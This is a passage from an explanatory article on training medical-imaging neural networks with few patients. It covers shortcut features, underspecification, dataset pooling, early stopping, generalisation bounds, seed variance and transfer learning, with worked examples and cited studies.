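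The cut-offs for calling a scan positive transferred much less well. At the cut-off chosen on NIH patients, the network flagged 42.4% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford's patients fairly well, with an AUC above 0.82, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not notice that the network was missing nearly every case.

### Why training favours the easy feature

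A network with two weights shows how gradient descent can lead a network to rely on a shortcut. Suppose each scan has an obvious marker and a faint lesion. In the training set, diseased patients have +3 for the marker and +1 for the lesion, and healthy patients have −3 and −1. The network multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products to get a score s, and gives the probability of disease as 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

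- Both weights start at 0, so every probability is 0.5.
- The derivative, calculated as in the earlier one-weight example, averages −1.5 for the marker and −0.5 for the lesion.
- With a learning rate of 0.4, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2.
- A diseased patient's score is now 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The marker contributes 1.8 of the 2.

Later steps keep the weights in the same 3:1 ratio and get smaller as the error shrinks, so the lesion's weight grows little once the marker has removed most of the error. At a hospital where the marker appears on healthy patients' scans instead, a diseased patient scores 0.6 × (−3) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.6, which gives a disease probability of 0.17. The network misclassifies every patient there, although the lesion is as visible as before.

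Gradient descent contributes to this problem, but another method would not necessarily avoid it. If we drew both weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero and kept every pair that classified all the training patients correctly, about 80% of those pairs would also fail at the second hospital. A stronger feature dominates the score under most settings of the weights, however we find them. In a deep network, it is harder to predict which features will be easy to learn. DeGrave found that the architecture used for COVID-19 could learn to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with AUCs of about 0.95 or more, even on outside scans, so both were available as shortcuts.

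Gradient descent can correct a network's reliance on the marker if the training set includes patients whose marker doesn't match their label, because the network makes large errors on them. Small datasets contain few such patients. If the marker matches the label in 95% of a hospital's patients, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no exceptions. A sample of 60 has a 5% chance of containing none and contains three on average. A network with 140,000 weights can memorise three patients and keep using the marker for everyone else. A sample of 600 would contain about 30 exceptions, which would be harder for the network to memorise and much easier for a person to notice.

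### Networks that tie at home and differ elsewhere

If the marker appears in exactly the patients who have the lesion, a network that uses the marker gets the same score as one that uses the lesion. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which network it returns can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

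In the mixed Mount Sinai and NIH data, recognising the hospital improved the score on held-out patients, so any procedure that selects for the best score will tend to use that shortcut. Under underspecification, by contrast, a network that relies on signs of the disease may score as well as networks that use shortcuts, but selecting for the best score does not favour it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera type did not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities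 clearly differed on the new type.

A hospital can easily repeat this experiment by training several networks from different starting weights and comparing their predictions on outside scans. Wide disagreement suggests a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that there is none, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### Five checks and what they can miss

Before it trains anything, the imaginary hospital with 100 patients can run the first check by tabulating each scan's label against its site, scanner, protocol and date. In the neuroblastoma training set of Purkayastha and colleagues, such a table shows that all 30 normal scans came from the home hospital and 22 of the 30 scans with metastases came from elsewhere. Weaker links are easy to miss. Suppose one scanner takes 60% of diseased patients' scans and 40% of healthy patients' scans in the long run. With 50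 patients in each group, a standard chi-squared test would detect the difference only about half the time.

A table also includes only what somebody recorded. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to discover that Mount Sinai stored its emergency department scans with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white.

The hospital should then predict the label from the metadata alone, using a simple model given the patient's age, sex, scanner and scan date. This can reveal combinations that don't show up in separate tables, such as older men scanned on one machine. If the model does well, the imaging network might reach a similar score without recognising the disease. But with 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, a predictor that is no better than chance will have an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so a result of 0.60 is only weak evidence that the metadata predicts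 the label. On the 20 test patients alone, the range is 0.24 to 0.76.

Metadata also omits properties of the image itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect specific shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. The networks detected both in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 radiographs assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

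The hospital can test the images more directly by masking the lesion, or the whole organ, in every scan and training a new network on what is left. DeGrave cites a study in which COVID-19 networks still performed well when given only the borders of the radiographs. With 20 test patients, however, the network would have to classify 15 correctly to make chance an unlikely explanation. A network that was truly 65% accurate without the lesion would do that only about a quarter of the time.

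A mask also hides any shortcuts it covers, and a real sign of disease outside it can be mistaken for a shortcut. Removing one shortcut doesn't solve the problem either. DeGrave cropped the radiographs to remove text markers and retrained the networks, but performance on outside scans did not improve, probably because the networks switched to other shortcuts.

Heatmaps that highlight the regions behind a prediction are an unreliable substitute for masking. On Stanford scans, Chapagai and colleagues found that the brightest point of their convolutional network's heatmap fell inside the abnormality for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists. Combining the network's confidence with a measure of how well the heatmap concentrated on the chest was barely better at identifying wrong predictions than confidence alone. DeGrave and colleagues got useful leads from heatmaps,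 but confirmed those leads by editing the scans.

Subgroup tests compare a network's performance on different kinds of patient. A well-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The patients without drains matter most because they are still awaiting treatment. If eight of the ten diseased patients in the hospital's test set had drains, the result for the others would depend on two people. D'Amour and colleagues considered 109 images of one skin type too few to characterise a network's performance on that skin type reliably, and the hospital's whole dataset is smaller than that.

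The last check is an external test, which uses patients from institutions that supplied no training data. A hospital with data from several sites can approximate this by training on all but one and testing on the site left out. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that randomly splitting data from all the sites between the training and test sets instead measures performance on a mix of sites the model has already seen.

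A small external test can miss a large drop in accuracy. A network whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 75% still has about a 23% chance of classifying at least 17 of 20 outside patients correctly. Even a large external test can't reveal a shortcut that works in both the training data and the external data. In both of the main COVID-19 datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had the disease, and patients with it were positioned differently in the image. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, and that shortcuts explained some of the performance that remained on the external test.

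### Pooling scans from many hospitals

Purkayastha and colleagues argue that networks generalise better when trained on images from a wider variety of institutions. The mammography results give this some support. Hickman and colleagues trained a third network on equal numbers of Hologic, GE and Siemens images, without increasing the number of women. It performed best overall on the test sets, but still did worse on GE images than the network trained only on GE.

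Pooling data can backfire when the site remains linked to the label. Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
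| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The stronger the link between hospital and disease, the better the networks did on a similarly mixed test set, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores may even have fallen, although each has a margin of error of about 0.09 because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases.

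Removing the link between a scan's source and its diagnosis can help more than adding scans. DeGrave built a third COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative scans came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Valencia dataset, but a network trained on it scored 0.80 on outside scans, up from 0.70. The smaller dataset still had several thousand images, so the result doesn't show that a few dozen well-matched scans would be enough.

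With only 100 patients, balancing the sites after data collection can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose site A supplied 45 diseased and 5 healthy patients, and site B supplied 5 diseased and 45 healthy ones. The site alone would then predict the correct label for 90% of patients. Keeping equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients from each site would leave only 20. The hospital could instead keep everyone and give the ten patients whose labels are uncommon at their site nine times the weight of the others. Those ten would then carry half the total weight, and the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the equivalent of only about 36 equally weighted patients.

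If every diseased patient came from site A and every healthy one from site B, the dataset would contain no exceptions to weight. DeGrave and colleagues note that training a network to ignore a scan's source would also fail, because source and disease would be indistinguishable in the data. The hospital would have to collect scans of healthy patients from site A or of diseased patients from site B.

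## Running gradient descent and deciding when to stop

The scans and labels of the imaginary hospital's 60 training patients will contain chance patterns, however carefully the hospital chooses the patients. Gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, and in a small dataset the weak ones are mostly noise, so training time greatly affects how badly a network overfits.

### Strong patterns first

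Suppose the training loss for a single weight w is (λ/2)(w − w*)², where w* is the value that fits the training data best. The curvature λ measures how steeply the loss rises as w moves away from w*. The gradient is λ(w − w*), so the weight moves quickly when the curvature is high. If it starts at 0 and takes very small steps, its value after time t is

w(t) = w*(1 − e^(−λt))

Time t here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, t = 5 takes 500 steps and t = 500 takes 50,000.

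A linear model with many features, fitted by least squares, follows the same formula along certain directions, each a combination of features. The curvature λ along a direction is how much that combination varies among the training patients. By t = 5, gradient descent has learned 99% of the best-fitting weight in a direction with λ = 1, but only 5% in a direction with λ = 0.01. By t = 500, it has learned nearly all of both.

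The best-fitting weight is also noisier in the weak direction. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², the best-fitting weight differs from the true weight by a random amount with variance σ²/(nλ). With n = 80 patients and σ² = 1, this variance is 0.0125 in the strong direction and 1.25 in the weak one.

Small samples create weak directions by chance. For 65 independent features, each with a population variance of 1, the standard approximation for the lowest curvature among n patients is (1 − √(65/n))². With 8,000 patients, this is about 0.83, and every combination of features varies roughly as much as it does in the population. With 80 patients, it is about 0.01, because some combination hardly varies in the sample. New patients do vary along that combination, so an error in its weight makes their predictions less accurate.

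Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the expected squared error of a weight whose true value is β:

β²e^(−2λt) + (σ²/(nλ))(1 − e^(−λt))²

The first term is the signal that the model has yet to learn, and the second is the noise that it has learned already. With 80 patients, and a true weight of 0.5 in both the strong and the weak direction, the formula gives these totals:

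| Training time | Learned, λ = 1 | Learned, λ = 0.01 | Squared error, both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.24 |
| 18 | 100% | 16% | 0.22 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 1.25 |

The training loss falls throughout, yet at t = 500 the weights are further from the true weights than they were before training. The best time to stop is about t = 18. It would be about t = 10 if the noise variance were twice as high, because noisier labels reduce the benefit of fitting the weak direction. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a more complex model. A hospital can't calculate the best time from the formula because it doesn't know the true weights.

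Advani and Saxe point out in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) that this kind of overtraining requires a fixed training set. If every step used new patients, each gradient would be an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole population, and there would be no particular sample to overfit. The imaginary hospital instead trains on each patient 100 times. Advani and Saxe also found that overtraining is worst when the number of weights equals the number of examples, as in double descent. A linear model with many more weights than patients has many directions with zero curvature. The weights never move in those directions, so they pick up no noise there.

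### Early stopping as a penalty

Ridge regression, an older remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty shrinks the best-fitting weight in each direction to a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of its value, where κ is the strength of the penalty. Setting κ to 1/t has much the same effect as stopping at time t. At t = 5, κ is 0.2, and ridge regression keeps 83% of the weight in the strong direction and 5% in the weak one, while early stopping keeps 99% and 5%.

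Ali and colleagues proved that, for any set of features, the expected squared error of gradient descent's weights at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t. If each method uses its best setting and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio is at most 1.22. For linear models, stopping gradient descent at the right time therefore protects against overfitting nearly as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method designed for the purpose.

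Stopping at the wrong time can hurt accuracy, especially if some labels are wrong. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, studied linear classifiers trained on two overlapping groups, with a fixed share of the labels flipped. In the settings they considered, the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent (its error above that of the best possible rule) shrinks as fast with more data as that of any method. In one of these settings, halving the excess error takes about 2.8 times as many cases. For linear classifiers that fit every training label, the excess error can shrink as slowly as 1/log n, where n is the number of cases. At that rate, halving it requires squaring the number of cases, for example from 80 to 6,400.

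This supports part of Stember and Shalu's complaint, since gradient descent does badly here if it runs until it fits every label. But the slow rate applies to every linear classifier that fits all the labels, however it was trained. The result also relies on an ideal stopping rule, which ends training when the weights reach four times the length of the best possible ones, a length nobody knows outside a simulation.

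Early stopping can make reliance on a shortcut worse. In the earlier example, an obvious marker has values of +3 and −3, and a faint lesion has values of +1 and −1. If the lesion always matches the label but the marker contradicts it in 3 of the 60 training patients, a least-squares fit to labels of +1 and −1 eventually gives the marker a weight of 0 and the lesion a weight of 1. But at t = 1, both weights are between 0.23 and 0.24. The marker's values are three times as large, so it outweighs the lesion, and the model misclassifies the three exceptions. It classifies them correctly only after t = 3.2, because the correction lies in a direction with a curvature of 0.17, compared with 9.8 for the direction it learns first. A hospital that stops early to avoid fitting noise may therefore stop before the exceptions have had much effect.

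### How much one patient can change the result

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) derives an upper limit on the generalisation gap from the effect of replacing one training patient. It compares two SGD runs whose training sets differ in a single patient. Both runs start from the same weights, follow the same random order and use one patient per step.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses a patient that both sets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, this step can't move the two sets of weights further apart.
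- With probability 1/n, the step uses the patient who differs. The distance between the weights then grows by at most 2ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the greatest possible length of the gradient.
- Adding up the steps gives an expected distance of at most (2L/n)Σηₜ, and multiplying by L converts this into a difference in loss.

If replacing one patient hardly changes the loss on any other patient, the training loss can't be much lower than the loss on new patients. The expected gap is therefore at most

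(2L²/n) Σηₜ

With L = 1, η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.25 for 80 patients and 0.0025 for 8,000. For comparison, predicting 50% for every patient gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69.

The larger dataset has an advantage partly because 1,000 steps use each of the 80 patients 12.5 times on average but leave most of the 8,000 unused. Training on all 8,000 for 12.5 epochs would take 100,000 steps, and the bound would be 0.25 again. At a fixed learning rate, the bound depends only on the number of epochs, so even a hospital with more data has to lower the learning rate or train for fewer epochs to reduce it.

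Neural networks don't have convex losses. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of the bound for non-convex losses between 0 and 1, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is now the step number. If all the constants equal 1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.011 for 8,000 patients and 1.13 for 80. The gap can't exceed 1 with such a loss, so the bound is uninformative for 80 patients.

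Even the convex bound limits only the average gap over possible training sets. One hospital's sample may produce a larger gap than average, and its future patients may come from a different population. The bound also doesn't limit the training loss. A network trained for zero steps is useless even though its expected gap is zero.

### Failing to fit and fitting too well

SGD can run on a non-convex loss surface, although Stember and Shalu claim that it assumes a convex one. The update rule needs only a gradient, or a suitable substitute at points where the loss has a kink. Convexity matters instead for proofs that training will reach the lowest point, and Maier and colleagues mention such a guarantee for convex problems. SGD also doesn't need a noise-free surface, since every mini-batch gradient is a noisy estimate.

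Because a network's training loss isn't convex, gradient descent can in principle get stuck at a poor local optimum, where the loss stays high. An overfitted network, however, gives nearly every training patient's correct label a probability close to 1, so its training loss is close to zero. Since cross-entropy can't go below zero, a better optimizer could barely reduce the loss further.

| Training loss | Loss on new patients, same hospital | Loss at another hospital | Likely problem |
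|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Failure to fit |
| Near zero | High | High | Overfitting |
| Low | Low | High | Dataset bias |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks that memorised random labels, an early sign that SGD has little trouble fitting training data. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on 50,000 photographs with random labels. Nearly all of the networks' predictions on the training images came to match the assigned labels, while test accuracy stayed near chance. Attri and Guth repeated the experiment with images made of random pixels and again got a nearly perfect fit.

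Attri and Guth also found that fitting does fail in some conditions, because narrow networks could not memorise large training sets. The width needed grew with the number of images, so this failure is less likely with only a few dozen scans.

A more plausible version of the trapping argument is that SGD finds a low point, but the wrong one. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, note that the training loss has many near-optimal points that generalise differently, and that the choice of optimiser affects which one a network reaches. However, a rival method that ranks networks by their training score can't use that score to distinguish these points either. In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 digits, SGD found perfect fits that generalised much better than those found by random sampling.

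Stember and Shalu could support the original claim by showing that the training loss stays high under SGD and falls under another method. The hospital should first rule out simpler causes of a high training loss, such as a low learning rate. In *A Disciplined Approach to Neural Network Hyper-Parameters*, Smith (2018) describes a small network that was still underfitting at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.004, its test loss fell faster and then levelled off, and its final accuracy was better.

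### Reading the curves with 20 validation patients

When the hospital plots training and validation loss, the training loss usually keeps falling, and overfitting appears as a rise in the validation loss. If the validation loss is still falling, the network may need more training, and if it has levelled off, more training will probably help little.

The validation loss can show overfitting when accuracy does not. Suppose a network assigns one patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.4, and later a probability of 0.01. It is wrong both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the patient's loss rises from 0.92 to 4.61. Smith recommends watching the loss for this reason, and shows a case in which the loss rose briefly while accuracy showed no sign of overfitting.

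In *Empirical Study of Overfitting in Deep Learning for Predicting Breast Cancer Metastasis*, Xu, Coen-Pirani and Jiang (2023) trained networks on 31 features from the clinical records of 4,189 patients to predict whether breast cancer would spread within five years. As the number of epochs grew, the AUC rose on the training patients and fell on the test patients. Each test group had about 840 people, and the team averaged the results over five such groups and 30 repeated searches.

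The imaginary hospital's curve would be far noisier. Suppose its network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for 80% of patients and 0.1 for the rest. The expected loss is 0.54, but with 20 validation patients the standard error is 0.20. If the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.9 to 0.1 for a single patient, the average validation loss rises by 0.11.

Changes between epochs are hard to detect as well. Suppose that between epochs 30 and 60 the network's true accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, because it starts misclassifying 10% of patients and starts classifying another 5% correctly. With 20 validation patients, the measured accuracy still has a 39% chance of staying the same or rising. Accuracy is measured on the same 20 patients at every epoch, so the curve may look smooth and still peak at the wrong epoch.

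A common rule is to end training when the validation loss hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, then keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss. Waiting prevents one bad epoch from ending the run, but it doesn't make a validation set of 20 patients more representative. The hospital would also use those patients to choose several other settings. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that relies less on validation data.

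### How long a network can learn before it overfits

If learning and overfitting happen at very different times, a rough stopping time is good enough. Montanari and Urbani studied this in networks with one hidden layer of m units. The labels in their model depend on a single direction in the data, plus noise, and training goes through three phases:

- At first the network finds the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together.
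- Training error then falls slowly while test error stays roughly level.
- After a time proportional to m, the network starts to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, test error rises, and the first layer loses the direction it had found, which they call feature unlearning.

In this theory, larger networks overfit later. But Montanari and Urbani increase the number of examples in proportion to the number of weights, so the result doesn't mean that a hospital with 60 patients can delay overfitting by widening its network. The separation between learning and overfitting also depends on small starting weights in the output layer, because large ones let the network fit the noise without learning the relevant direction well. Their analysis uses an approximation from physics that agreed well with SGD runs on small simulated networks. They rigorously proved only a weaker result, that overfitting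 can't begin before a time that grows with m.

Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, found that feature unlearning can occur even when every SGD step uses new examples. Whether it occurred depended on the shape of the relation between the data and the labels, and on the size of the output layer's initial weights.

The effect of dataset size is clearest in diffusion models, which generate images instead of classifying them. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces. The models needed about 100,000 steps to produce good images, however many photographs they were trained on. They began to copy training photographs after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs. On those figures, a model trained on fewer than about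 330 photographs would start copying before it produced good images, so no stopping time would avoid both copying and poor images.

Copying came later with more photographs even when every step used the whole training set, so the number of times the model had seen each photograph can't explain the delay. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found the same proportional delay in a simpler network with both SGD and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The threshold of 330 shouldn't be applied to a scan classifier, but the results suggest that a small dataset leaves less time between learning and overfitting.

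Attri and Guth's results for classifiers are consistent with this. Their fitted curves imply that with 50,000 photographs, a network needs about 12 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on true labels and 36 on random ones. With 3,125 photographs, it needs about 34 and 59. Memorising random labels thus takes three times as long as fitting true ones in the large set, but only 1.7 times as long in the small one. They didn't test datasets as small as a hospital's.

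Some networks memorise their training examples and begin to generalise only much later, which is known as grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses an arithmetic task to study this as a race between memorising and generalising. Early stopping would end such a run too soon. But an exact arithmetic rule is very different from a noisy diagnosis, so grokking is a weak reason for a hospital to keep training after its validation loss has risen.

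### Other settings that limit overfitting

In the one-weight example, a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to the best fit by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 1, a rate of 0.5 halves the distance, while a rate of 2.5 overshoots and makes it 1.5 times as large. A lower rate slows training but does not necessarily limit overfitting as early stopping does. In deep networks, Smith found signs of overfitting when the rate was too low, and describes high rates as a form of regularisation, a measure that limits overfitting.

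Smaller mini-batches give noisier gradients and more updates per epoch. Smith counts small batches as a form of regularisation, but Xu and colleagues found less overfitting with larger ones. This may be because they held the number of epochs fixed while varying the batch size, so larger batches also meant less training.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in addition to the usual update:

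w ← (1 − ημ)w − η∇L

Here μ is the strength of the decay. In the linear example, μ = 0.1 limits the model to 91% of the best-fitting weight in the strong direction and 9% in the weak one, however long training continues. Hardt and colleagues' bound for a convex loss with this penalty is 2L²/(μn), which doesn't depend on the number of steps. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 80 patients, the bound is 0.25. Too much decay weakens the model's response to real signs of disease as well as to noise.

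Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the prediction can't depend too heavily on any particular combination of them. All the units are active when the network processes a new scan. Hardt and colleagues showed that a simplified form of dropout, which sets part of the gradient to zero, tightens their bounds because each patient's data then changes the weights less.

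Augmentation changes the training images instead of the update rule. The hospital might rotate each scan by a few degrees or vary its brightness, while keeping the label. This teaches the network that such changes don't affect the diagnosis, and varying the brightness can also make the network rely less on brightness as a shortcut. But even with 20 versions of each scan, the data still come from only 60 people. Some changes also make the label wrong. For example, mirroring a chest radiograph moves the heart to the other side, which is an abnormality doctors look for.

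The best value of each of these settings depends on the others. In one of Smith's examples, very high learning rates cut training from 80,000 steps to 10,000, but only worked with weak weight decay. A hospital that applies every available measure against overfitting at full strength risks a network that fails to fit its training data. Xu and colleagues found that the learning rate, how quickly it falls during training, and the batch size tended to affect overfitting more than dropout did. Their networks used clinical records, so the ranking may differ for images.

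### Differences between random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it determines the starting weights, the order of the patients, the units that dropout switches off and the random changes made by augmentation. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can therefore produce different networks.

With fewer training scans, the training loss has zero curvature in more directions. A linear model of 10,000-pixel scans, trained on one scan from each of 60 patients, has at least 9,940 such directions. Training leaves the weights in those directions at their random starting values, which don't affect predictions for the training scans but do affect predictions for new ones. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend small starting weights.

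Attri and Guth compared their 20 networks' predictions on images not used in training. The predictions of networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. Networks trained on random labels became more confident as training went on, yet their predictions differed more, and across different starting weights each category was equally likely to be predicted for a given image. Training on a few dozen scans with a faint sign of disease probably gives results between these extremes. Neither this experiment, which used 50,000 photographs, nor D'Amour and colleagues' work with ten eye-disease networks measured how much predictions differ with a dataset that small.

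The hospital can measure the variation between seeds by training ten networks with different seeds and reporting the average and range of their scores. Averaging the ten predicted probabilities for each patient cancels some of this variation, but it doesn't reduce sampling error, because all ten networks learned from the same 60 people. If the ten networks classified between 14 and 18 of the 20 test patients correctly, and a new training method beat SGD by two patients in a single run of each, the difference could easily be due to the seed.

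## Starting from pretrained weights

A hospital can take a network that somebody else has trained on a larger set of images and continue training it on its own 60 patients, rather than starting from random weights. This is known as transfer learning. The update rule stays the same. The hospital only decides which weights to start from and which of them to freeze, or keep unchanged during training.

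Pretrained weights traditionally come from a network trained to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The hospital replaces the last layer, which produces the 1,000 probabilities, with a new one that starts with random weights and produces the probability of disease. The earlier layers turn each scan into a list of numbers called features. Fine-tuning means continuing to train some or all of the pretrained weights.

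Pretraining doesn't always need labels. In self-supervised learning, the right answers come from the images themselves. For example, a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a scan, and contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same scan. A foundation model is a network pretrained on a large, varied dataset for use in many tasks.

### Why a good start saves patients

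The earlier example of early stopping had 80 patients and two weights, one in a strong direction (λ = 1) and one in a weak direction (λ = 0.01). Both had a true value β of 0.5 and started at zero. If a weight starts at w₀ instead, its expected squared error after training time t is

(β − w₀)²e^(−2λt) + (σ²/(nλ))(1 − e^(−λt))²

Only the first term has changed, because the model now has to learn only the difference between the starting value and the true one. If training stops at the best moment, the total error for the two weights is as follows:

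| Starting value of both weights | Error before training | Lowest error | Best stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 59 |

Starting from zero, the model would need about 6,100 patients to match what it achieves with 80 when it starts from 0.4, if the curvatures stayed the same. Starting from −0.5 is worse than no pretraining, an effect called negative transfer.

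Freezing a weight at 0.4 keeps its squared error at 0.01 and adds no noise. Fitting it completely replaces that error with the noise variance σ²/(nλ). With 80 patients, this variance is 0.0125 in the strong direction and 1.25 in the weak one, so freezing is slightly better in the strong direction and far better in the weak one. With 8,000 patients, the variances would be a hundred times smaller, and fitting the strong weight would be better. Hospitals with fewer patients therefore gain more from freezing, provided that the pretrained weights are close to the right values.

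If the hospital freezes everything except the new last layer, it trains a linear classifier on fixed features. With 768 features, a common number in brain MRI models, the classifier has 769 adjustable weights instead of many millions. Its cross-entropy loss is convex, so it has none of the local optima that worried Stember and Shalu. But 769 weights are enough to fit almost any labelling of 60 patients, so the hospital still needs early stopping or weight decay. Good features help mainly by making the disease a strong pattern, which gradient descent learns before the noise.

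Between these extremes, the hospital can unfreeze only the last few layers or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained grid of weights fixed and adds the product of two narrow, trainable grids to it. For a 768-by-768 grid, using narrow grids of width 4 reduces the number of adjustable weights from 589,824 to 6,144.

### What ImageNet gave medical networks

By 2019, starting from ImageNet weights was standard practice in medical imaging. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this improved the detection of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. With about 250,000 training images, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 24 million weights, only from 0.964 to 0.967. A network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 0.958 with either starting point.

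The benefit for ResNet-50 was larger when there were fewer images:

| Training images | AUC, random start | AUC, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Raghu and colleagues attribute much of this benefit to the size of ResNet-50. With 5,000 images, two networks about a third as large scored 0.936 when trained from random weights, and starting from ImageNet weights raised their scores by at most 0.003. Switching to a smaller network without pretraining therefore gave more than half the improvement that pretraining gave ResNet-50.

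Some of the benefit of pretraining did not depend on learned features. In one experiment, the team drew new random weights for each layer of ResNet-50, with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights, which destroyed every pattern the network had learned from photographs. With 10,000 images, the AUC was still 0.944, about three-quarters of the way from the result with the usual random start to the result with the ImageNet start. SGD is evidently sensitive to the scale of its starting weights, which gives Stember and Shalu's complaint some support, but a better-scaled random start fixes much of the problem without a new optimiser.

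The features that the network did reuse were mostly simple patterns in its lowest layers. Even the smallest of these training sets had 5,000 images, so the experiments don't show how much ImageNet weights would help with 60 patients.

### Pretraining on radiology images

A photograph usually has one large subject, whereas the sign of a disease may be a small change in texture. *RadImageNet* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore assembled 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images from 131,872 patients and trained four standard networks on them. It then compared the resulting weights with ImageNet weights as starting points for eight tasks.

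| Task | Images | AUC, ImageNet | AUC, RadImageNet | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules | 349 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 9.4 (2.6 to 16.2) |
| Breast lesions | 780 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.7) |
| Knee ligament tears | 1,021 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 4.8 (1.7 to 8.8) |
| Meniscus tears | 4,201 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
| COVID-19 or not, CT | 9,050 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 6.1 (2.2 to 10.0) |
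| Pneumonia, radiographs | 26,684 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.9 (−0.2 to 4.0) |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, CT | 58,766 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.7 (−1.4 to 4.7) |
| Brain haemorrhage | 573,614 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.9 (−1.7 to 3.4) |

RadImageNet's advantage tended to be larger on the smaller datasets, although four of the eight intervals include zero. Each AUC is averaged over 24 training set-ups, some with nearly every layer frozen. A hospital would use only the best set-up for each starting point, and the gap between those could be smaller.

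In *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, a replication, Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) found the opposite ranking to Mei and colleagues. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on seven datasets, and ImageNet weights gave the best result on six. On the 780 breast images, the best AUC was 0.951 from ImageNet weights, 0.910 from RadImageNet weights and 0.852 from a random start. They used a lower learning rate and longer training than Mei and colleagues, and attribute the disagreement to the choice of network and hyperparameters.

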